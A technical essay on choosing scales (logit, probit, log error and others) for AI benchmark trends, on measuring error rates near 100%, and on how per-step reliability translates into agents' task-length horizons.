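Log error, −ln(1 − p), and the logit differ only by ln(p), which approaches 0 as the accuracy p approaches 1. At 99% accuracy, log error is 4.61 and the logit is 4.60, while at 10% they are 0.11 and −2.20. When nearly every answer is right, the odds (successes per failure) are almost equal to one divided by the error rate, so halving the errors roughly doubles the odds. The odds are almost equal to the accuracy when nearly every answer is wrong, so doubling the accuracy roughly doubles the odds and raises the logit, but barely changes log error. For a small gain in accuracy, the change in log error is p times the change in the logit. The two changes differ by 5% at 95% accuracy, and at 10% the change in the logit is ten times as large.

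An analyst looking only at scores above 90% will reach much the same conclusion on either scale, but the choice matters a great deal for a series that starts at 10% and ends at 95%.

The probit, Φ⁻¹(p), is the point on a normal distribution, or bell curve, that has a share p of the distribution below it, measured in standard deviations above the average. If the difficulties of a test's questions follow a bell curve, steady progress in capability gives a straight line in probits. In *Other Choices of Link*, a chapter of his Princeton lecture notes, Rodríguez derives both the probit and the logit from the idea that an unobserved quantity, made up of a systematic part and random noise, produces a success whenever it passes a threshold. Normal noise leads to the probit, and logistic noise leads to the logit. In his example, a survey of contraceptive use, the probit and logit models fit almost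 equally well.

Rodríguez points out that the logit and probit are nearly linear functions of each other between 10% and 90%. In that range, one probit is about 1.8 logits. The scales differ more at the high scores that leading models now get, because the logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal. Going from 90% to 99% is 2.40 logits or 1.04 probits, while going from 99% to 99.9% is 2.31 logits or 0.76 probits. A system that cuts its errors tenfold at regular intervals therefore seems to improve steadily on the logit scale but to slow down on the probit scale.

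Data will seldom show whether the logit or the probit scale is right. Rodríguez says that analysts would need extremely large samples to distinguish even the complementary log-log scale, which has a visibly different shape, from these two. LibreTexts' *Modeling with Other Links*, a statistics textbook, advises analysts to check a logit model by refitting it with the probit, and to suspect the model if the results differ. This check is sensible, but the two fits will nearly always agree in the middle of the range, and a disagreement above 95% may only reflect the different tails of the two scales.

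Scores of exactly 0% or 100% are infinite on both scales. The usual fix is to add a small constant to the successes and to the failures before taking the logit, but the size of the constant can change the result. Suppose one model gets 99 of 100 questions right and its successor gets all 100. The gain is 1.1 logits with a constant of 0.5 and 2.4 logits with a constant of 0.1. Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, suggest using the smallest non-zero proportion in the data as the constant, but warn that estimated slopes can still depend on it. A better method is logistic regression, which fits the line directly to the counts of right and wrong answers. It needs no added constant because it treats 100 out of 100 as a score that a system with a true success rate of, say, 99% will often get.

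### Complementary log-log and negative log accuracy

The logit and probit are symmetric, so counting failures instead of successes changes only the sign of the values. The complementary log-log, ln(−ln(1 − p)), is not symmetric. It is the logarithm of log error, and it suits cases in which one success among many chances is enough.

If a system has a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 20% with 1 attempt, 36% with 2, 59% with 4 and 83% with 8. Log error is proportional to the number of attempts, so each doubling of attempts doubles it and raises the complementary log-log by 0.69. Equal steps on the complementary log-log scale therefore correspond to multiplying the number of attempts, or the rate at which successes arrive, by the same factor.

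Rodríguez notes that the scale is close to the logit for low scores and climbs more slowly than either the logit or the probit for high ones, so the two rises in the opening table are nearly equal. Scores of 0% and 100% are again infinite. The asymmetry can also be useful in educational testing. Shim, Bonifay and Wiedermann (2022), in *Parsimonious asymmetric item response theory modeling with the complementary log-log link*, used the curve to model the chance that a person answers a question correctly, where such models normally assume a symmetric curve. In simulations, they found that they could estimate it from small samples.

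Negative log accuracy, −ln(p), suits tasks with several steps where a single failure makes the whole task fail. The steps' chances of success multiply, so their negative logarithms add. Equal distances on this scale represent equal proportional changes in the success rate. An accuracy of 0% has a value of infinity, and 100% has a value of zero. Near 100%, the value is almost the same as the error rate (0.051 at 95% accuracy), so halving a small error rate barely moves the plotted point.

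Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's time-horizon data. Task length here is the time a human would need. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount. Plotting negative log accuracy against task length then gives a straight line. Under this model, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time.

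*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a different process that leads to the logit. Longer tasks are more likely to contain one very hard step, and the agent succeeds if its strength is enough for the hardest step. The odds of success are then the agent's strength divided by the task's length, so the logit falls in a straight line against the logarithm of length. The two processes give these success rates for an agent with a time horizon of one hour:

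| Task length | Constant chance of failure per minute | Hardest step decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 minutes | 93% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 67% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 33% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

The hardest-step model also predicts a fitted slope of about 1 for every agent. In METR's data, the slopes for fourteen AI models were between 0.71 and 1.13, which is reasonable support. According to the post, both models explain the data about equally well, and neither is complete. The constant-chance model doesn't account for agents recovering from small mistakes, and the hardest-step model doesn't account for them failing on easy steps.

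Even a very good fit would not identify the process that produced the data. Ord later concluded that an agent's risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the curve of success against task length can't support that conclusion, because a mixture of tasks with different but constant risks can produce the same curve.

For example, an agent might have a half-life of 1 hour on half the tasks at every task length and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall success rates at 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours would then be 73, 58, 45 and 36%. If every task carried the same constant risk, negative log accuracy would double with each doubling of length. Here it grows by only 70%, then 48%, then 30%, as though the agent became less likely to fail in each hour the longer it worked, although the hourly risk within each task never changes.

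Zhao's remedy is to run every task more than once. In the example, the agent passes both runs on 36% of the four-hour tasks, because it tends to succeed on the same ones each time. If all four-hour tasks were equally risky, the figure would be 45% of 45%, or 20%. Repeated runs provide information about the process that single runs can't, whatever vertical axis is used, though Zhao's method assumes that runs of the same task are independent.

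Logarithms of accuracy also appear in research on how scores depend on training. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) relates a model's average error on benchmarks to its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. In its formula, error falls from a high starting level, and the total drop from that level is multiplied by a constant factor each time loss decreases by a fixed amount. Plotting the logarithm of this drop against loss therefore gives a straight line, but plotting the logarithm of the error does not.

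Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, propose that negative log accuracy follows a power law in C, the amount of computation used in training:

−ln(p) = A/C^α,

where A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark. A power law becomes a straight line only after another logarithm, so the quantity to plot is ln(−ln(p)). This mirrors the complementary log-log, with successes and failures swapped. It also reverses the answer in the opening table. The rise from 50% to 60% lowers ln(−ln(p)) by 0.31, and the rise from 90% to 95% lowers it by 0.72. A chart labelled "log accuracy" can therefore favour either rise, depending on whether its axis is itself logarithmic.

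Their formula assumes a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%, though an appendix gives a version with a lower ceiling. For multiple-choice tests, they first subtract the guessing rate, which they estimate from ten very small models.

### Why the logit replaced the arcsine

Statisticians had to deal with bounded scores long before AI benchmarks existed. For much of the twentieth century, their standard way to equalise sampling error across scores was the arcsine transformation, arcsin(√p), which runs from 0 at a score of 0% to 1.57 at 100%. A proportion based on n trials has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. After the transformation, the variance is about 1/(4n) at any score, so statisticians could use simple methods that assume equal variances.

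Warton and Hui found that about 40% of the papers analysing proportions in the journal *Ecology* in 2008 and 2009 still used the arcsine transformation. They object that a step in arcsine units has no clear meaning, whereas a step in logits multiplies the odds by a constant factor. They also show that the arcsine can give nonsensical predictions, because the sine curve used to convert back to proportions alternately rises and falls. In a study of how much leaf area plants lose while their leaves expand, a straight line through the raw percentages predicted a loss of −1.3% for leaves that take 19 days to expand. The arcsine line predicted 0.42% at both 5.35 and 19 days, although the fitted relationship was supposed to rise with expansion time. The logit line predicted 0.76% at 19 days and 0.005% at 5.35 days.

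The same thing would happen at the top of an AI benchmark. A score of 95% is 1.35 on the arcsine scale. If that value rises by 0.1 a year, the forecasts for the next four years are 98.4, 99.9, 99.4 and 97.0%, so the forecast score falls after the second year despite steady improvement on the arcsine scale.

In Warton and Hui's simulations, logistic regression was also better than the arcsine at detecting real differences, but much of this advantage in small samples came from a higher rate of false alarms. After they corrected for this, a version of logistic regression that allows for extra variation between groups usually kept an advantage of 5 to 15%, while plain logistic regression often did worse than the arcsine in the smallest samples.

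Laurencelle and Cousineau (2023) still defend the arcsine. In *Analysis of proportions using arcsine transform with any experimental design*, they build a full set of tests on the fact that its variance depends only on the sample size. The logit's variance also depends on the score. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 0.20 logits at a score of 50% and 0.46 at 95%, but about 0.05 arcsine units at both. *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end?*, part of the documentation for their ANOPA software, claims in reply to Warton and Hui that logistic regression gives far too many false alarms. Its examples have three yes-or-no results per group, whereas the smallest groups in Warton and Hui's simulations had three proportions, each out of twelve trials. Most AI benchmarks have hundreds of questions, so this objection matters little for them.

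In *Arcsine-based transformations for meta-analysis of proportions*, a paper on combining medical studies, Lin and Xu (2020) accept that the arcsine stabilises the variance but recommend fitting a model to the counts instead. Such a model accounts for the unequal errors by itself and can still use the logit scale. This is the strongest option for a trend in benchmark scores if the number of questions is known. Some tests award partial credit, so their scores aren't counts of right answers. For these scores, Methods Blog's *Stuck between Zero and One* (2019) describes beta regression, which models values between 0 and 1 without transforming them.

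### When the percentage itself matters

Sometimes a metric is best plotted without a transformation. Customers of Intercom, which sells customer-service software, have paid for each request that its AI agent, Fin, resolves without a human. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) reports an average resolution rate of 67% and charts it as rising 1% every month, based on the company's own figures.

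For a support team with 10,000 requests a month, each extra percentage point means that staff handle 100 fewer requests and the team pays for the software to handle 100 more. This is true whether the rate rises from 67% to 68% or from 97% to 98%. On the logit scale, the second rise would look about nine times as large as the first, which would not help a manager plan a budget. If Intercom's chart eventually flattens near 100%, it will correctly show this manager that the remaining savings are small, because staff will have few requests left to hand over, even if the software is still improving.

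A trend plotted on a raw scale can still be hard to interpret for other reasons. Intercom says that Fin has been taking on harder requests, so the resolution rate may understate its improvement. The company has also switched from charging for resolutions to charging for "outcomes", which include cases where Fin does part of the work and hands over to a person as instructed. A chart that switched from one measure to the other could jump without any change in the software.

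Few benchmark percentages have such a direct meaning. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on LessWrong, argues that most benchmarks are collections of tasks whose number and weighting are partly arbitrary, so a one-point gain doesn't represent a fixed amount of anything. The post is less critical of measures in natural units, such as an agent's profits or METR's time horizons. It is still disputed whether transforming an arbitrary percentage into logits produces true units of capability.

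The value of a percentage point also depends on the use. *General capability*, an essay on the same problem, contrasts an autopilot with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs. For the autopilot, only the last fraction of a percent may count, while for the scientific system, any success rate above zero could be transformative. Log error would suit the autopilot, but it would make the scientific system's first few successes hard to see, and those bring most of the value.

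### Choosing the scale after seeing the data

The worked example in the first section, in which capability rose by one unit a year, shows how much freedom the choice of scale allows. Between years 3 and 6 the scores were 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The yearly gains, calculated before rounding the scores, are:

| Scale | Year 3 to 4 | Year 4 to 5 | Year 5 to 6 | Apparent trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
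| Raw score (points) | 23 | 15 | 7 | slowing |
| Probit | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.49 | slowing slightly |
| Logit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | steady |
| Log error (halvings) | 0.89 | 1.17 | 1.33 | speeding up |
| Odds | 1.7 | 4.7 | 12.7 | speeding up sharply |

The logit gives the right answer here only because the example used logistic difficulties. With real scores, nobody knows the answer in advance, and an analyst who wants to report a slowdown, a steady trend or an acceleration can find a standard scale that shows it. If the analyst tries all five scales and publishes the one with the straightest line, readers will take the line as evidence of steady progress, although it is straight mostly because the analyst selected the scale that made it so. With only a few scores, the analyst will almost certainly find a scale that makes the line look straight. In the previous section, a ceiling of 96.6% made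 three models' gains in logits equal, and an analyst free to adjust the ceiling could have chosen that value just because it made the line straight.

Statisticians call this kind of freedom "researcher degrees of freedom". According to *Addressing researcher degrees of freedom through minP adjustment* (2024), combining it with selective reporting leads to more false positives and exaggerated effects. If a test for a change of pace gives a false alarm 5% of the time, five independent tries will produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Tests on five scales of the same scores are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

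The simplest safeguard is to write down the scale, the floor and ceiling, and the reason for choosing them before plotting anything. If several scales are defensible, the analyst can report all of them. This is a small multiverse analysis, which *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured* (2019) describes as running every reasonable version of an analysis and interpreting the results together. A choice is reasonable if it has firm theoretical or statistical support, which rules out scales that only make the line look better. AI Impacts similarly measured AlexNet's jump on three scales. A finding that holds on every defensible scale is much safer than one that depends on a single scale, and a finding that reverses between scales should be reported with the scale used.

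A commenter on the Y-axis post objects to this caution, defending the extension of a straight line even when someone has used a simple transformation to straighten it, and asks for a counterexample. The objection has some merit, because a standard formula with nothing to adjust leaves the analyst much less room to search for a straight line than a movable ceiling does, and a scale found by looking at data may still capture something real.

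A scale can be tested on results that played no part in choosing it. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula partly because the data looked roughly straight on the scale it uses. They also rejected a plain power law for accuracy, which can only bend downwards, because scores on some benchmarks first curved up and then flattened. They fitted the formula to smaller training runs and predicted the scores of held-out models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 for a more flexible curve with six parameters instead of two. Each formula did better on six of the benchmarks, so the test supports the simpler one but doesn't rule out the other. They left runs scoring within 5 points of chance out of the fit because those scores were too noisy, so there is less evidence for the formula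 near chance.

They compared the two formulas by their errors in accuracy, and any comparison of scales should do the same, with all predictions converted back to percentages. Measures of fit such as R², the share of variation that a line explains, are not comparable across scales because the variation itself differs between them. A line that explains 99% of the variation in logits may predict next year's score worse than one that explains 97% of the variation in raw accuracy.

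## Measuring error rates close to zero, and what they mean for long tasks

The logit and log-error scales stretch both the top of the range and the random error in scores there. A test's questions are usually a sample of those its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. As the comparison with the arcsine showed, this sampling error grows near 100% when measured in logits. The scales that show the leading models' progress most clearly therefore also make a single test's scores for those models the least precise.

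### Why failures set the precision

Suppose a system has a true accuracy of p and answers n independent questions. Its measured score will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. To convert a small change in the score to logits, multiply it by the steepness of the logit, which is 1/(p(1 − p)). The standard error in logits is therefore

√(p(1 − p)/n) × 1/(p(1 − p)) = 1/√(n p(1 − p)).

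For a test of 200 questions, this gives:

| True accuracy | Expected failures | Standard error (points) | Standard error (logits) | Questions needed for 0.14 logits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 100 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 200 |
| 95% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.32 | about 1,050 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 | about 5,050 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.24 | about 50,000 |

When p is close to 1, n p(1 − p) nearly equals the expected number of failures. The standard error is about one divided by the square root of that number, and the correct answers add almost no information. The approximation fails in the last row because a system with 99.9% accuracy has an 82% chance of getting all 200 questions right, and a perfect score has an infinite logit.

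Comparisons between models have the same problem. If one model gets 196 of 200 questions right and its successor gets 198, the gain is 0.70 logits, about the same as a rise from 50% to 67%. But the standard error is 0.87 logits for the gain from 196 to 198 and 0.21 for the rise from 50% to 67%, so only the latter is convincing. If both models answered the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question, which removes the noise from the choice of questions. But only questions that exactly one model failed show a difference between them. At best, the successor solved two of the four questions that the older model failed and failed no new ones. Even that is weak evidence, because if the models were equally accurate, both questions would favor the successor a quarter of the time by chance.

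### Intervals near 100%

Researchers often report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The usual method takes the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes two ways this method fails when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a system answers every question correctly, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. If it makes only a few mistakes, such as one to three on a 200-question test, the interval extends past 100%.

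They recommend two alternatives. The Wilson interval considers every possible true accuracy and keeps those for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors. It calculates the standard error at the possible accuracy, not at the observed score, so a perfect score no longer produces a standard error of zero. For an observed score p, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

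The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After S correct answers and F failures, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + F) distribution, and the 95% interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile.

| Correct out of 200 | Usual interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 190 | 92.0% to 98.0% | 91.0% to 97.3% | 91.0% to 97.2% |
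| 198 | 97.6% to 100.4% | 96.4% to 99.7% | 96.5% to 99.7% |
| 199 | 98.5% to 100.5% | 97.2% to 99.9% | 97.3% to 99.9% |
| 200 | 100% to 100% | 98.1% to 100% | 98.2% to 99.99% |

Cutting the usual interval off at 100% would remove impossible values but not make the interval reliable. If the true accuracy is 99%, a system gets all 200 questions right 13.4% of the time, and the usual method then gives a zero-width interval at 100%, which misses the true value. Across all possible scores at this accuracy, the usual 95% interval contains the true value only 86.5% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the Wilson interval.

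Bowyer and colleagues found a similar but smaller problem when they averaged over the whole range of accuracies. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results, with 3 to 100 questions each and true accuracies spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage even in small samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval contained the true accuracy at least as often as stated, but was wider than necessary.

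All these formulas assume independent questions. Several questions about one passage of text are not independent, because a model that misreads the passage may fail them all. Repeated runs of the same question aren't independent either. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian about METR's data, in which models attempted each task several times. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Two hundred questions run five times therefore give much less information than 1,000 different questions. The intervals also don't allow for faulty questions, which cause failures that look just like the system's own.

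If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. A system with an error rate of e has a (1 − e)^n chance of passing all n trials. Setting this to 5% and solving for e gives about 3/n, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. A system that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have an error rate of 1%, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. To rule out error rates above 0.1% with the same confidence, a tester needs 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

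### A benchmark as a sensor

A benchmark is like a sensor that gives precise readings only within a certain range. To put numbers on this, one can take the curve from the first section, score = σ(α(C − D)), and add random noise of the same size at every score. The uncertainty about capability is then the noise divided by the steepness of the curve:

uncertainty in C = noise / (α p(1 − p)).

Here C can be the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, estimated from results on many benchmarks. On a curve fitted to Epoch's data for Tier 4, the hardest group of FrontierMath problems, a score of 50% corresponds to an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75 and a score of 95% to 176 ± 4. The uncertainty is larger at 95% because the curve is 5.3 times as steep at 50%. These two points also imply that one logit on Tier 4 corresponds to about 4.9 ECI points and that the noise in the Tier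 4 score is about 4 percentage points.

The model's assumption of constant noise is crude, because scores tend to scatter less near the ends of the range than in the middle. The model also measures only how far scores fall from the fitted curve on a fixed set of problems, so it leaves out the error from which problems happened to be chosen for the test. Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, so the sampling formula above gives an error of about 1.5 ECI points at 50% and 3.5 at 95%. The ± 0.75 in the middle is therefore too narrow for generalising beyond these problems.

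GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the private problems in the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, or 40 out of 41. The full set has 43 problems, two of them public, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and calls the benchmark saturated. On the curve above, 97.6% converts to an ECI of about 180 ± 8, but Epoch put Astra's ECI at 167. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, so the gap of about 13 points is almost a year of progress.

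Luck on 41 problems can't easily explain this. On the same curve, an ECI of 167 corresponds to a score of about 75%, or 31 problems. A model with a 75% chance of solving each problem would solve 40 or more about once in 9,000 tries.

The correction of the problem set is a better explanation. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 an ECI of 158.7, which the curve converts to a Tier 4 score of 35%. Digital Applied reported a score of about 35% for the model before the correction and 72.5% afterwards. The curve therefore seems to describe scores on the old problems, many of which had faults that lowered scores.

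If the curve keeps its steepness but shifts to pass through 72.5% at an ECI of 158.7, it predicts a score of 94% for Astra, or 38 to 39 problems out of 41, so solving 40 would not be surprising. On the same curve, a score of 97.6% would convert to an ECI of about 172 ± 8, a range that includes 167. This adjustment is only a rough check because it rests on one model's scores, partly from secondary sources. The remaining difference could come from noise or from Astra being better at mathematics than at the other skills in the index. Epoch's estimates also have errors. Its 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model before Astra, was 159.3 to 165.8.

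Even a correct curve would give an imprecise estimate this close to the ceiling. On the original curve, a model that solves 39 of the 41 problems gets an ECI of 176, one that solves 40 gets 180, and one that solves all 41 gets infinity. The step from 39 to 40 equals about three months of progress at 14 points a year. In the middle of the test, one more problem adds half a point, or less than two weeks of progress.

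The same problem affected an attempt to measure how long a task Astra can complete without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* first gives an estimate of 150 minutes, but Astra had saturated ten of the benchmarks behind it. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would score 0% on them, lowers the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Leaving out benchmarks on which results did not vary between questions gives 9 minutes, which the post describes as probably too low. Without real tasks that Astra sometimes fails, the estimate depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions about harder tasks.

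### From step accuracy to task length

Small error rates matter most when a task has many steps. If a system completes each step with probability p, the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing t steps is p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s:

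H = ln(s)/ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

For small error rates, −ln(p) is almost equal to the error rate, so the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate doubles that length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point but allows tasks ten times as long.

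Suppose the length of task that a model completes half the time starts at one step and doubles at regular intervals. Its accuracy per step then has to rise from 50% to 71, 84, 92, 96, 98 and 99%. The gains in accuracy shrink even though the task length grows from 1 step to 64, which is the illusion in Sinha and colleagues' title. Their formula shows that a flattening accuracy curve is compatible with exponential growth in task length. For that growth to continue, developers would have to keep halving the error rate, and the formula gives no reason to expect that they will.

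The formula also turns a small uncertainty in accuracy into a large uncertainty in length. A model that gets 198 of 200 single steps right has an estimated accuracy of 99% and an estimated length of 69 steps, but the Wilson interval for its accuracy corresponds to lengths from about 19 to 250 steps. If a model makes no mistakes in 300 single steps, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its error rate at 1%, so we can only conclude that it can complete at least 69 steps half the time. In general, the length that a perfect record can establish is less than a quarter of the number of steps tested.

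Testing long tasks avoids some of this difficulty because their success rates are closer to the middle of the range. If the formula's assumptions hold, a tester can use 200 attempts at a 69-step task to measure an error rate of 1% to within about 10% of its value. An estimate from 200 single steps is typically off by a factor of two. The longer tasks contain far more steps in total, but the tester still has only 200 results to mark.

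### A test of pure execution

Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment in which the length of the task was the only real difficulty. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned each word in a set of common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, and added that number to a running total. The prompt supplied the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

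They tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and had them answer without written reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, and the larger models could continue for longer without a mistake. Even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant error rate, a 50% chance of completing 15 steps without a mistake corresponds to 95.5% accuracy per step. First-step scores from 100 samples could not have predicted this difference between models, because even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of 3%.

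Accuracy also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. With an entirely correct history, models were somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long inputs reduce accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost none of this drop. But all these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the history contained more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a history full of errors with more errors.

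However, self-conditioning can't by itself explain the short task lengths in the experiment. A run counted as successful only if it had no mistakes, so the result depended entirely on when the first mistake happened. Before then, the history contained no errors for the model to copy, so first mistakes must have had other causes, such as the growing length of the conversation. Self-conditioning matters more for work that can tolerate or repair a few mistakes, where it makes recovery less likely.

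Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With "thinking" mode switched on, the accuracy of Qwen3 models stayed stable at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier history also helped the models without this mode, but telling them to check their answers did not completely solve the problem.

In a second test, the models received many words at once and had to return the total in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues searched for the largest number of words at which each model was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table shows the results for leading models with reasoning in 2025, and the accuracy per step that would follow from the formula.

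| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied accuracy per step | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% | 1.0 |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% | 5.2 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% | 18.6 |

All four models would look about equally good on a test of single steps, with scores above 99.8%, although one could handle a task 18 times as long as another. In 1,000 single-step questions, GPT-5 and Claude-4 Sonnet would each usually make one mistake or none. The implied accuracies shouldn't be read as true step accuracies, because they assume a constant error rate and because a model can add many numbers in groups instead of one at a time. Sinha and colleagues say that improvement on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real-world tasks, where an agent may have many possible actions and more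 than one correct plan.

### Half-lives for AI agents

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. The constant-risk model from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, introduced in the previous section, avoids this problem by measuring a task's length in minutes of human working time, so it doesn't matter how the task is divided.

Under the model, the 90% horizon (the task length at which an agent succeeds 90% of the time) should be about 1/7 of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70, and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. If all horizons double every seven months, as METR had estimated, agents should reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after they reach 50%, and 99.9% about six years after. These waits are proportional to the doubling time, so if it were four months, the wait for 99% would be about two years.

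METR's data broadly support the claim that horizons are much shorter at higher success rates, but they don't closely match the predicted ratio. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%, while a constant risk of failure would put the 80% horizon at 19 minutes. Ord considered this difference within the margin of error for one model. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are generally four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts 3.1 times. The paper also says that it has too few tasks to measure 95% horizons confidently, so there is hardly any direct evidence for the predictions at 99% and 99.9%.

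Human success rates fall more slowly as tasks get longer than a half-life model predicts. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure were constant over time, as the model assumes, they would succeed only about 6% of the time on tasks eight times as long, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. People may be better than AI at correcting their mistakes. But the data combine people of different abilities, and such a group would show a slower decline even if each person had a constant risk.

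### Whether the risk changes during a task

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his suggestion of a constant risk. He had seen a new analysis that fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, k:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

Here t is the length of the task and λ sets the overall scale. The risk is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for humans was about 0.37. Ord found it persuasive that every model's k was below 1 by more than chance would explain.

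The change makes a large difference at high reliability. The table compares the Weibull, half-life and log-logistic curves, all set to a 50% horizon of one hour. METR uses the log-logistic curve, and *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* derives it from a single hardest step.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a four-hour task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-life (k = 1) | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 6% |
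| Log-logistic (slope 1) | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull (k = 0.6) | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 20% |

The log-logistic and Weibull curves agree about four-hour tasks but differ by a factor of 12 on the 99% horizon. Ord quotes a factor of 20 and says the log-logistic fits slightly better overall. He calls horizons at 99% reliability "deeply uncertain". None of these curves is very reliable this far from the data. For example, with the human value of k, the Weibull curve gives a person whose 50% horizon is one hour a 99% horizon of 0.04 seconds.

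However, as the previous section explained, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling risk, so Zhao turned to repeated attempts. If the risk within each task is constant, two attempts at a task carry as much risk as one attempt at a task twice as long. The curve for passing both attempts should then match the curve for passing one attempt, shifted by exactly one doubling of task length. The shift will be smaller if the risk rises during a task, because an attempt less than twice as long already carries double the risk, and larger if the risk falls.

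Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data and found no model whose shift was clearly larger than one doubling. Many of the most capable models had shifts that were clearly smaller, which would mean that the risk rises. Attempts launched together might fail for a shared technical reason, which would make the shift look too small, so Zhao also compared only attempts from different batches. The shift was still clearly below one doubling for all five leading models in the older release and for three of the five with enough data in the newer release.

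A separate analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, supports the same conclusion. On average, the task length at which one attempt had a 50% chance of success was about 2.3 to 2.4 times the length at which four attempts had a 50% chance of all succeeding. If the risk of failure were constant within each task, the ratio would be four.

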